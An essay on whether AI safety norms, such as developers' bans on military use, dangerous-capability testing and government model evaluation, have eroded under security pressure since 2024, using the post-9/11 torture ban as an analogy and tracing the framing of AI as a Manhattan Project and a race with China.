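# Have AI safety norms been eroding under security pressure since 2024?

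## Which AI safety norms existed at the start of 2024

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how the companies and governments that build, buy or oversee AI should behave to prevent it from causing serious harm. They developed around general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains such a model once, and customers then use it in ways the company cannot fully foresee. Few laws covered these models at the end of 2023. The main constraints on developers were their own public promises, their rules for customers, and the prospect of criticism from staff, researchers and officials.

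Since the start of 2024, several developers have loosened their bans on military use, participants in American policy debates have compared advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, and governments have turned their AI safety institutes towards security and competitiveness. People disagree about whether this means that safety norms have eroded, partly because they disagree about how firmly those norms were established to begin with. Three expectations are at issue: that developers keep general-purpose models out of weapons and war; that they test for dangerous capabilities and hold a model back when its safeguards fall short; and that governments examine the most capable models for a broad range of harms, and cooperate in doing so.

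### What a norm is

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement in their field that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because a norm concerns what someone ought to do, breaking it draws disapproval, and whoever breaks it usually feels a need to explain. Their example is the American government's explanation of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. The government would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. Norms can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for this kind of criticism and justification as evidence of them. They also distinguish norms from behaviour, since a norm can exist while some actors violate it, and they note that norms can be weak or strong.

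A law, unlike a norm, is backed by the coercive power of a state. Laws and norms often don't match. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) gives the examples of file sharing, where social norms conflict with intellectual property law, and the many strong professional norms about good software that have no legal standing.

A company sets its own policy and can rewrite it. The policy becomes part of a norm only when others share the expectation it sets and hold the company to it. Finnemore makes the same point about states, using the example of commercial cyber espionage. American condemnation did not create a norm against it, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. She also distinguishes norms from principles, which set a goal but often don't specify who has to do what.

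Habits also differ from social norms, because they do not depend on other people. *Norms in the Wild* (Bicchieri, 2017) gives the example of umbrellas, which people carry in the rain whatever their neighbours do. People follow a social norm because of what they believe others do and approve of. An AI company that avoids military contracts because they are too much trouble has a habit or a business plan, while one that avoids them because its engineers and peers would object is following a norm. The two look the same from outside, which makes it hard to say afterwards how much of a norm there was.

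### Keeping models out of weapons and war

This expectation goes back to a dispute at Google. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Work argued in the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), that the Department of Defense had to "move much faster" on AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. (The department, also called the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The department's analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of video. According to the department, the software's first job was to detect 38 classes of objects, especially in the fight against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

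Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 through an intermediary. The Intercept and Gizmodo exposed the deal in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives played it down as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" (IT-Online, 2018). Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. Google replied that its part was "nonoffensive" because its software would not fly drones or launch weapons.

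On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March. A week later Greene (2018) announced in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would not support the use of AI in weapons. She also promised that Google would keep working for the military on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare, so the limit left much other military business open from the start. CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

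When companies began to sell access to large language models, they put similar limits, of varying breadth, into their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses of a model whose weights anyone could download. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from designing or using weapons and from "battlefield management applications", but did not ban military customers as such.

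*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers and found that six explicitly prohibited weapons-related content: the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Google is not among them because its pledge was in a separate set of principles. The survey appeared in April 2024, after OpenAI had changed its wording, but the situation at the end of 2023 cannot have been very different. Only a minority of developers had this rule in their policies, though they included several of the most prominent. Klyman described norms on use restrictions as having only "begun to emerge". Google's pledge was more than five years old, but the other companies' prohibitions were much newer.

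Usage policies bound customers by contract, but the developer could change the terms. Under Anthropic's policy, a customer who broke the rules risked a warning or the loss of access. Outsiders knew very little about enforcement. Of ten leading developers that Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies. Klyman also pointed out that a developer could negotiate a permissive private contract with a weapons manufacturer while the public still believed the published ban applied. OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce its military ban, and the site later found signs that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. A developer that ignored the expectation would probably have faced protest, resignations and bad press, as Google had.

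Some large companies never shared this norm. Microsoft was a major defence contractor throughout, and by January 2024 it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was reselling OpenAI's tools. Amazon was already selling cloud services to the government when Google tried to enter that business, as Fortune reported in *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Palantir and Scale AI sold openly to the US military. The Chinese developers in Klyman's survey, including Baidu and DeepSeek, forbade users to endanger national security but did not explicitly ban weapons content.

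The armed forces did not either. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, had put the race to adopt AI on a par with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and from that standpoint a refusal by the best AI companies was a danger. The Pentagon did have ethical principles for AI, but they governed how the military should use it and were written on the assumption that it would. In November 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks called AI a key part of the department's "warfighter-centric approach to innovation", but cautioned that most current products were not yet mature enough to comply with those principles.

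The ban on weapons work concerns safety as well as ethics, although many people would call it only an ethical norm. CBS News wrote of Google planting its "ethical flag", and the employees who wanted Google out of "the business of war" objected to the purpose of the work, so a perfectly reliable system would hardly have satisfied them. But OpenAI listed military use among activities with a "high risk of physical harm". Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that language models are biased and prone to invent facts, so using them in warfare would probably mean more civilian casualties. The ban also matters for any question about security pressure, because armed forces have a more direct reason to want it removed than any other limit.

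### Testing for dangerous capabilities and holding back

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the list in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The first is to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. The companies undertook to look at whether a model could

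- make it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems;
- control physical equipment, or make copies of itself;
- contribute to bias and discrimination.

They also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, 2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The companies promised to test whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but the commitments did not cover sales to armies, so Palantir and Scale AI could sign and still make such sales.

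The commitments were voluntary, and those that mentioned particular models applied only to ones more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House wrote in the preamble that companies have a duty to ensure products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

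The promise to hold back came from safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined safety levels according to what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if the safeguards for a level were not ready. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI said it would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

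By the end of 2023, fifteen companies had promised the White House that they would test their models, and two of them had also said in some detail when they would hold back. By Finnemore's standard, testing better qualifies as a norm, because a group of companies had accepted it together and in public. Holding back was closer to the policy of two firms. Both commitments were less than six months old. A company that broke its word faced criticism but no set penalty. Companies that never signed, including all Chinese developers, faced even less.

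### Governments examining frontier models

Governments discussed AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The countries included the United States and China but not Russia.

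*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from unusually powerful AI models. The harms it covered included deliberate misuse, loss of human control, risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and disinformation. The signatories also wanted governments to address fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. They gave developers of these models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included testing and evaluating them. They also resolved to build their own testing tools and expertise and to support an international network of safety research. The declaration does not mention military use.

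The Declaration is not a treaty and has no penalties. Much of it is closer to principle than to norm in Finnemore's sense, because each government remained free to follow its own approach according to "national circumstances". Finnemore also warns that states often sign texts without sharing the beliefs in them, so this one-page text is weak evidence that the United States and China expected the same things of each other.

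Two new institutes began to put the expectation into practice. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the time of the summit to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and share what it learned with other governments. Its founding remit covered the risks of AI helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, harming society and escaping human control. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency. Its first tasks included writing guidance for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content.

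At the start of 2024, both institutes were two months old. They could get access to a model only with the developer's consent, and neither could block a release. The closest thing to a binding rule was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

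## How a norm regresses, and what the torture ban after 9/11 shows

The ban on torture was far older and stronger than any of these AI norms, yet it weakened in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Political scientists who study how norms weaken now treat it as the standard case, but still disagree about how much of the ban survived.

### The norm life cycle and its reversal

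Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into three stages. A norm emerges when campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to accept a new standard. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this after the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Many new norms never get past this stage. If enough states accept one, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade follows, in which more states adopt it at a faster rate, partly because others have done so and they want to look like respectable members of the group. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, as with women's right to vote, which few still argue about.

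Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Twenty was about a third of the states that existed in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms rarely start to spread quickly before about a third of states adopt them. It also matters which states join. A ban on land mines needs support from some of the countries that make them, so Britain and France may well have helped the ban spread when they backed it in 1997. It spread even though the United States refused to back it. The one-third figure is based on states, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold in an industry with a handful of leading companies.

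This model has no stage in which people begin to dispute a norm they once took for granted. *Norm regress* (McKeown 2007) added one. In norm regress the life cycle runs backwards, so that people contest an established norm, weaken it and perhaps lose it. McKeown argued that the torture ban had regressed in this way inside the United States, and that key members of George W. Bush's administration had acted as norm revisionists. A revisionist works to change what a norm requires, whereas a mere violator breaks it and perhaps hides the fact. In a later article, which Charli Carpenter discussed on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2012, McKeown compared the administration's tactics with those of the land mine campaigners, except that the administration turned a humanitarian issue into a security one. Scholars call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that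 exceptional measures seem justified.

Kutz (2014), in *How Norms Die*, describes the same decline as it would look inside a government's deliberations. A norm at full strength works as a filter, so that officials never consider the forbidden option. (Someone who gets hungry on the way home does not usually weigh up stealing food from a market stall.) When the norm weakens, officials start to weigh it against other things. Later they mention it but give it no weight. Kutz lists four signs of decline, though he does not expect every norm to show all of them:

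- officials discuss options that they used to exclude;
- they treat the norm as something to weigh, where before they had treated it as a prohibition;
- they discuss the norm and its enforcement mainly as obstacles to get around;
- they stop referring to the norm at all, even for show.

### The torture case, step by step

The United States helped draft the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a federal crime. The ban is absolute, even in war or any other emergency. In 1999 the American government told the UN committee that oversees the convention that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. Kutz thinks the ban held in the armed forces and the CIA because interrogators feared prosecution, had learned in training that coercion was criminal, took pride in getting information without it, and believed that American prisoners of war would suffer if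 their own side tortured. The Clinton administration did hand captives over to allies willing to torture them, but Kutz counts even this as evidence for the norm, because officials collected diplomatic assurances that would let them deny involvement.

After the attacks, the CIA was told to "take the gloves off", presumably by Vice President Dick Cheney, according to Kutz. Officials feared another attack, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, and some feared for their own lives. Kutz calls the reasoning that followed a "utilitarianism of fear". Officials stopped limiting themselves to the options their principles allowed and compared every option by how many American lives it might save. Under this reasoning, if an imagined attack is catastrophic enough, even a very small chance of preventing it outweighs any objection, so nothing remains forbidden. Torture could then pass for the ethical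 choice, which Kutz considers essential to its success.

The CIA and the Defense Department had two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, turn a course that taught American soldiers to resist torture into a programme for carrying it out. Officials called the programme "enhanced interrogation", and it included waterboarding. The methods spread from the CIA's secret prisons to Guantánamo and then to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq.

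Since torture was a crime, officials also needed a legal defence. Between August 2002 and September 2003, lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments wrote what critics called the torture memos. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, identify three arguments in them. The first was that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan. The second redefined torture. In a memo of 1 August 2002, the Justice Department lawyer Jay Bybee wrote that physical pain counted as torture only if it was like the pain of organ failure or death. The law professor Harold Koh remarked that a definition this narrow would have cleared Saddam Hussein. The third was that the president could override domestic and international law and authorise torture.

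Narrowing the definition of torture leaves the ban in force for whatever still falls within the definition. Letting a president override the ban goes further, because the ban's core is that it has no exceptions, and with an override no act is certain to be prohibited. Schmidt and Sikkink therefore conclude that the administration was covertly attacking the validity of the norm, although in public it seemed to dispute only how the norm applied to terrorists. The administration never announced that torture was acceptable, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said in 2005 that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances".

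Some of the strongest resistance came from military lawyers and professional interrogators. The Justice Department withdrew the memos in 2004 and replaced them with others closer to international law, but the CIA continued the practice until late 2007. In 2005 Congress gave officials retroactive immunity. The CIA programme held at least 119 prisoners, and forty foreign governments actively took part.

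American opinion changed as well. In a November 2001 poll, 66% of respondents could not imagine a situation in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. In 2004, after the Abu Ghraib photographs came out, 32% said torture was never justified and 43% said it was often or sometimes justified. In 2009 the figures were 25% and 50%. The 2001 question was worded differently, so the 66% and 32% are only roughly comparable. Still, if the 2001 poll is right, officials turned to torture while most of the public rejected it, and public acceptance grew later. Kutz argues that such norms are fragile in democracies because the public panics and policymakers invoke an overriding public interest. The polls fit McKeown's account better, in which officials led and opinion followed, although officials may well have feared how voters would react to a second attack.

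On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. He did not try to hold anyone accountable for the earlier programme, and Schmidt and Sikkink think this kept the norm against torture weak. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". His administration drafted an order to return to Bush-era policies but had not put any of them into effect when Schmidt and Sikkink wrote, largely because the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment resisted.

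### Did the norm die?

Kutz argues that the ban stopped constraining American policy, though he allows that a norm can lie dormant and revive, and that Obama arguably revived this one. The first three of his signs are easy to find in the record. The fourth is missing, since officials from Rice down kept insisting that they did not torture. If a norm is dead when breaking it no longer needs justifying, the torture ban did not die even in the United States. But it came close enough that the government could break it for years with almost nobody being punished.

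Kutz considers the objection that the norm had always contained an unstated exception for emergencies, which 9/11 merely triggered. He replies that the law provided for no exception, that the military and the FBI taught their people that the ban was absolute, and that nobody in office said otherwise in public before 2001. *How Norms Die: A Response* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) argues instead that the ban had never been strong, because in the 1990s the United States felt secure and had no use for torture. It adds that great powers observe such limits when they expect their opponents to do the same, and al-Qaeda would not. This is hard to settle from the American record alone, since a norm that nobody has a reason to break looks the same as a strong one. The military's training supports Kutz's view, while Clinton's transfers of prisoners lend at least a little support to the opposing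 one.

Carpenter also criticized McKeown for relying heavily on the American public's apathy as evidence, when the better test of an international norm is how other governments react. Schmidt and Sikkink later supplied much of the missing evidence, using four measures of a norm's strength.

Concordance means states accept the norm as legitimate. No state left any of the three main treaties against torture. More of the states that joined the UN convention after 2000 opted out of oversight by its committee, but 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty. Such objections had been rare before.

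Schmidt and Sikkink used leaked American diplomatic cables to study third-party reactions, meaning what others do about violations. European governments complained, at first privately and with little effect. Some went further, and Dutch worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed a troop deployment to Afghanistan for almost two and a half years. But other governments used the American example to excuse their own abuses. When an American official raised the abuse of detainees in the Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament answered that "the world is different since 9/11" and pointed to Guantánamo.

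The damage shows in compliance, meaning what states actually do. Schmidt and Sikkink used a dataset that rates torture in 202 countries on a scale from 0 to 2, and found that the average level had stayed roughly flat since 2000. Before 2001, the scores of the forty governments that actively helped the CIA did not differ significantly from those of other countries. Afterwards they got worse by comparison, though not among the democracies in the group.

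The ban grew stronger in its implementation, which covers laws, monitoring and enforcement. Two states had issued standing invitations to UN human rights investigators in 1999, and 117 had by 2017. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for a kidnapping, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against several governments that had helped the CIA. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the expectation of enforcement did much to protect the norm, because officials who thought they might end up in court were the most reluctant to cooperate.

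The result abroad is therefore mixed, with no cascade towards accepting torture. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that violations can even make a norm more precise. After disputes with Israel and the United States, the UN committee stated explicitly in 2008 that the ban was absolute.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, object to the idea of norm death. They regard compliance as a poor measure of a norm's strength, because norms belong to larger structures and can survive many violations. They argue that norms instead become obsolete, are replaced or change in content. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, treats the same three processes as ways in which a norm regresses, and adds regression to the life cycle as a fourth stage. Part of this dispute is about words. Percy and Sandholtz use "death" to mean that a norm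 no longer exists in any form, which is a very high bar. They would say that a ban with a large new exception has been modified, while McKeown would say it has regressed, but the choice of term makes no difference to the prisoners the exception covers.

Panke and Petersohn argue in *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) that a norm regresses only when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. A precise norm in a changing environment then tends to die, because nobody can stretch its wording to fit the new situation, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives but is read more narrowly. Lesch also cites their 2012 article, *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes*, for the view that violations are likely to weaken a norm when no formal mechanism enforces it. If they are right, a flatly worded ban in a company's usage policy is more likely to disappear, while a general promise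 to be responsible is more likely to be quietly narrowed.

### Seven questions for the AI cases

The torture case and the research around it suggest seven questions to ask about each AI norm.

1. Was there an established norm? Several actors should have accepted it in public before the change, and people should have criticised those who broke it.
2. Is a security threat the stated reason? What decision-makers said at the time counts for more than what they said afterwards. Since people can also use a threat as a pretext, it matters whether the change followed some new danger, as the torture programme followed the attacks.
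3. Does a powerful former upholder lead? The United States had helped to write the torture ban, so its example gave cover to others. A company that published a limit and then dropped it would count. Palantir, which always sold openly to the military, would not.
4. Does it proceed by reinterpretation and exceptions? Bybee kept the word "torture" and emptied it. A developer might similarly keep a rule against "harm" while removing the examples that gave it content.
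5. Do others follow because of it? Two companies may loosen the same rule because they want the same contract. It is better evidence if the later one cites the earlier, as the Gambian speaker cited Guantánamo, or if those who worked closely with the leader change more than those who did not.
6. Do penalties fall on those who keep the norm? Finnemore and Sikkink describe how states use censure and material sanctions to bring norm-breakers into line, so this would be the same machinery in reverse. In the torture case officials mostly overruled and sidelined their opponents. A government that excludes a supplier for keeping a limit, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, would be going further.
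7. Is the change fixed in law, contracts and institutions? The Bush administration relied on memos and secret orders, and Obama could end the programme with a signature. The immunity that Congress wrote into law was harder to undo.

The answers shouldn't simply be added up, because without an established norm there is nothing to regress, whatever the other answers are. Reinterpretation alone is weak evidence, since companies often revise their policies. The evidence for regress under security pressure is strong when an actor that once upheld the norm cites a threat, loosens the norm and leads others to do the same. *How Norms Die*, a short essay by Fazal and Gunitsky that shares its title with Kutz's article, says norms can die slowly, as small violations at the edges accumulate, or quickly, when powerful states withdraw their support. Because small violations can accumulate, a series of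 minor changes deserves attention even when none of them would matter alone.

### Rival explanations

The obvious alternative explanation is money. Armed forces are large customers, and safety testing takes time that a company could spend getting ahead of its competitors. If money explains the changes, we would expect companies to loosen their rules for profitable civilian uses too, and to do so when a contract or a funding round is in prospect, whether or not any threat has grown. If a company gives up revenue to keep a limit, that is evidence that norms still have some influence. The two explanations are hard to separate because a perceived threat also raises military spending, so security pressure may reach a company as a business opportunity.

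A change of government could also be responsible. President Trump replaced President Biden in January 2025, and new administrations often undo their predecessors' work. In that case, most of the changes should come after that date, follow party lines, and resemble what the administration did in areas unrelated to security. Changes made in 2024, or by governments that had no election, would count against this explanation.

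Alternatively, the AI safety norms may have been too new to be established. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and a promise that a few companies abandon after a year may never have become a norm. If so, we would expect a company to change its rule without explanation and hardly anyone to object. Staff protests and lengthy public justifications would suggest that a norm had existed.

One norm may be replacing another. People who think AI companies in a democracy ought to help defend it also hold a norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that no norm is bad to the people who promote it. Showing replacement would take evidence that people criticise companies for refusing military work, not just that companies now do it. Ideally there would also be rules about how to do the work properly. Replacement can still count as regress, since the old norm has lost its hold either way.

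Finally, a limit can become obsolete. If a developer barred a use because its models were unreliable, and later published tests showing they had become reliable enough, dropping the limit would be reasonable.

### Where the analogy is weak

The torture ban is an absolute treaty obligation on states, and violating it is a crime in the United States. The AI norms are recent and mostly voluntary, so they were weaker to begin with and revisionists needed much less effort to change them. The Bush administration had to commission pages of legal argument to get around the ban, whereas a company can delete a line from its usage policy in an afternoon. The absence of elaborate reinterpretation in an AI case therefore does not show that a norm is healthy. The AI norms also lacked the protection that Schmidt and Sikkink found important, since hardly anyone expected to end up in court for breaking them.

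The roles also differ, because in the torture case a government revised a rule it had accepted for itself, whereas the Pentagon is objecting to limits that a supplier imposed on it and that it never accepted. The word "regress" also suggests a loss. That is easy to accept for torture, but people disagree in good faith about whether a developer should withhold its models from the armed forces of an elected government. Kutz confines his argument to norms about the use of force by states. A ban on weapons work is fairly close to those norms, but a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities has little to do with them.

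Kutz's other example, assassination, may be a better comparison for the weapons norm. The US ban rested on an executive order rather than a criminal statute, and its scope in international law was debatable. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings, and in a poll that August 68% of Americans disapproved of them. The United States carried out its first reported drone strike on an al-Qaeda suspect the next year. Officials acted more calmly than they had over torture, drones made killing at a distance cheap and politically safe, and few in the military seem to have objected. By 2014, when 66% of American voters supported drone strikes abroad, Kutz judged that a broad prohibition had become a broad permission.

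## How AI came to be framed as a Manhattan Project and a race

American officials could cite 9/11 when they set aside the bans on torture and assassination. AI has had no comparable event, and people who treat it as a matter of national survival argue mostly from a forecast that machines will soon surpass humans at all mental work and that the first country to build them will dominate the rest. This argument changed as it moved from a self-published essay to a US executive order in about seventeen months.

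### What securitisation requires

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue only when someone claims that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, such as a state or a species, and an audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then take measures that ordinary politics would rule out, including secrecy, emergency spending and breaking rules. If the audience has not accepted the claim, it is only a "securitising move". They do not ask whether the threat is real, so the theory can be useful even to people who think the dangers of AI are real.

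A persuasive case for treating an issue as an emergency usually includes a threat to survival, a point of no return, and a way out if people act in time. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde think it is usually better not to treat issues this way, because an emergency cuts short the normal debate about drawbacks and alternatives. An emergency that everyone already believes in is also bad for norms, because anyone who breaks them has a ready excuse.

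In the American AI debate, the speakers have included a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and President Trump. Some see a threat to the survival of democratic countries, while others see a threat to the American lead in technology, which would be a lesser loss. Several audiences matter, because Congress controls the money, the president can issue orders, the companies own the models and could refuse to cooperate, and voters can punish the politicians. The exceptional measures under discussion include a government crash programme, first claim on scarce equipment, military secrecy and exemption from safety rules. Only the last would amount to norm regress by itself.

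### From an essay to the White House

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph, online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He had worked there on keeping very capable AI under human control. Most people had never heard of him before, according to Fortune (2025). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after.

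The chapter summaries that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published contain most of the elements of a securitising move. They present the threat as existential. Superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner also thought the point of no return was close. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), reported his warning that China's ruling party would get hold of crucial American research within a year or two unless laboratories were better protected. The way out was a government project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

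Aschenbrenner did not ask anyone to relax safety rules. He warned that "failure could easily be catastrophic" in controlling superintelligence, and he wanted a comfortable lead over China partly so that the United States would have room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. He also had money at stake. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI that, according to Fortune, became a $1.5 billion hedge fund. The fund gains if investors come to share his expectations, although he may simply have invested in what he believes.

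In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, gave the idea official backing. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and enough funding to support them, but it didn't specify an amount. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance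 of power. The recommendation would not have relaxed or added any safety rules.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission got the crash programme. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay against events in May 2026 and found that most of its technical predictions were holding up but most of its political prescriptions were not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for an AGI project. The government had even loosened export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

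On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI without mentioning the Manhattan Project. This removed the basis for making developers report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, he signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). His party had promised the repeal during the campaign, partly because it said Biden's order imposed left-wing ideas. An ordinary change of government explains most of this, though the word "dominance" does put the new policy in terms of international rivalry.

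In November 2025, Trump himself declared in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He ordered the Energy Department, whose national laboratories go back to the bomb project, to build a research platform that would combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models on the data and build AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of them.

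Trump's order provides no funding, and he repeatedly made the work conditional on available funds. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Trump also claimed no emergency powers, did not mention AGI and relaxed no safety rules. He did add security rules requiring outside partners to meet "the highest standards of vetting" and comply with classification and export controls.

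On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. His post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), gave the Force the job of coordinating the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI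 companies, among others. Associated Press reported no budget or legal powers for it, and no request to relax safety rules. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the Force suggests that Trump sees AI as a security matter, but the inclusion of the country's consumer protection regulator suggests that the Force is not devoted only to security.

Over these two years, the claimed threat became less severe as the people describing it became more powerful. Aschenbrenner feared for the survival of the free world, and the Commission feared losing a close race. Trump wanted to win or keep winning, and a country comfortably ahead is not in mortal danger. Only the essay is a full securitising move by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's standard. The White House adopted the essay's best-known comparison but left out most of its claims of an emergency.

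Trump has still used the race as a reason to refuse safety measures. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. He resisted because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He used the framing against a proposed restraint rather than an existing norm.

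### Is there a race, and should anyone run it?

Much of the case for the framing is hard to dismiss. Armed forces already use AI, and a large lead in it could come to matter as much as a lead in nuclear weapons once did. Chinese intelligence has good reason to steal model weights, and a start-up is poorly placed to stop it. If a less scrupulous government builds superintelligence first, safety rules that only American companies followed will not have protected anyone. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Earlier warnings that the American lead was small then looked more credible.

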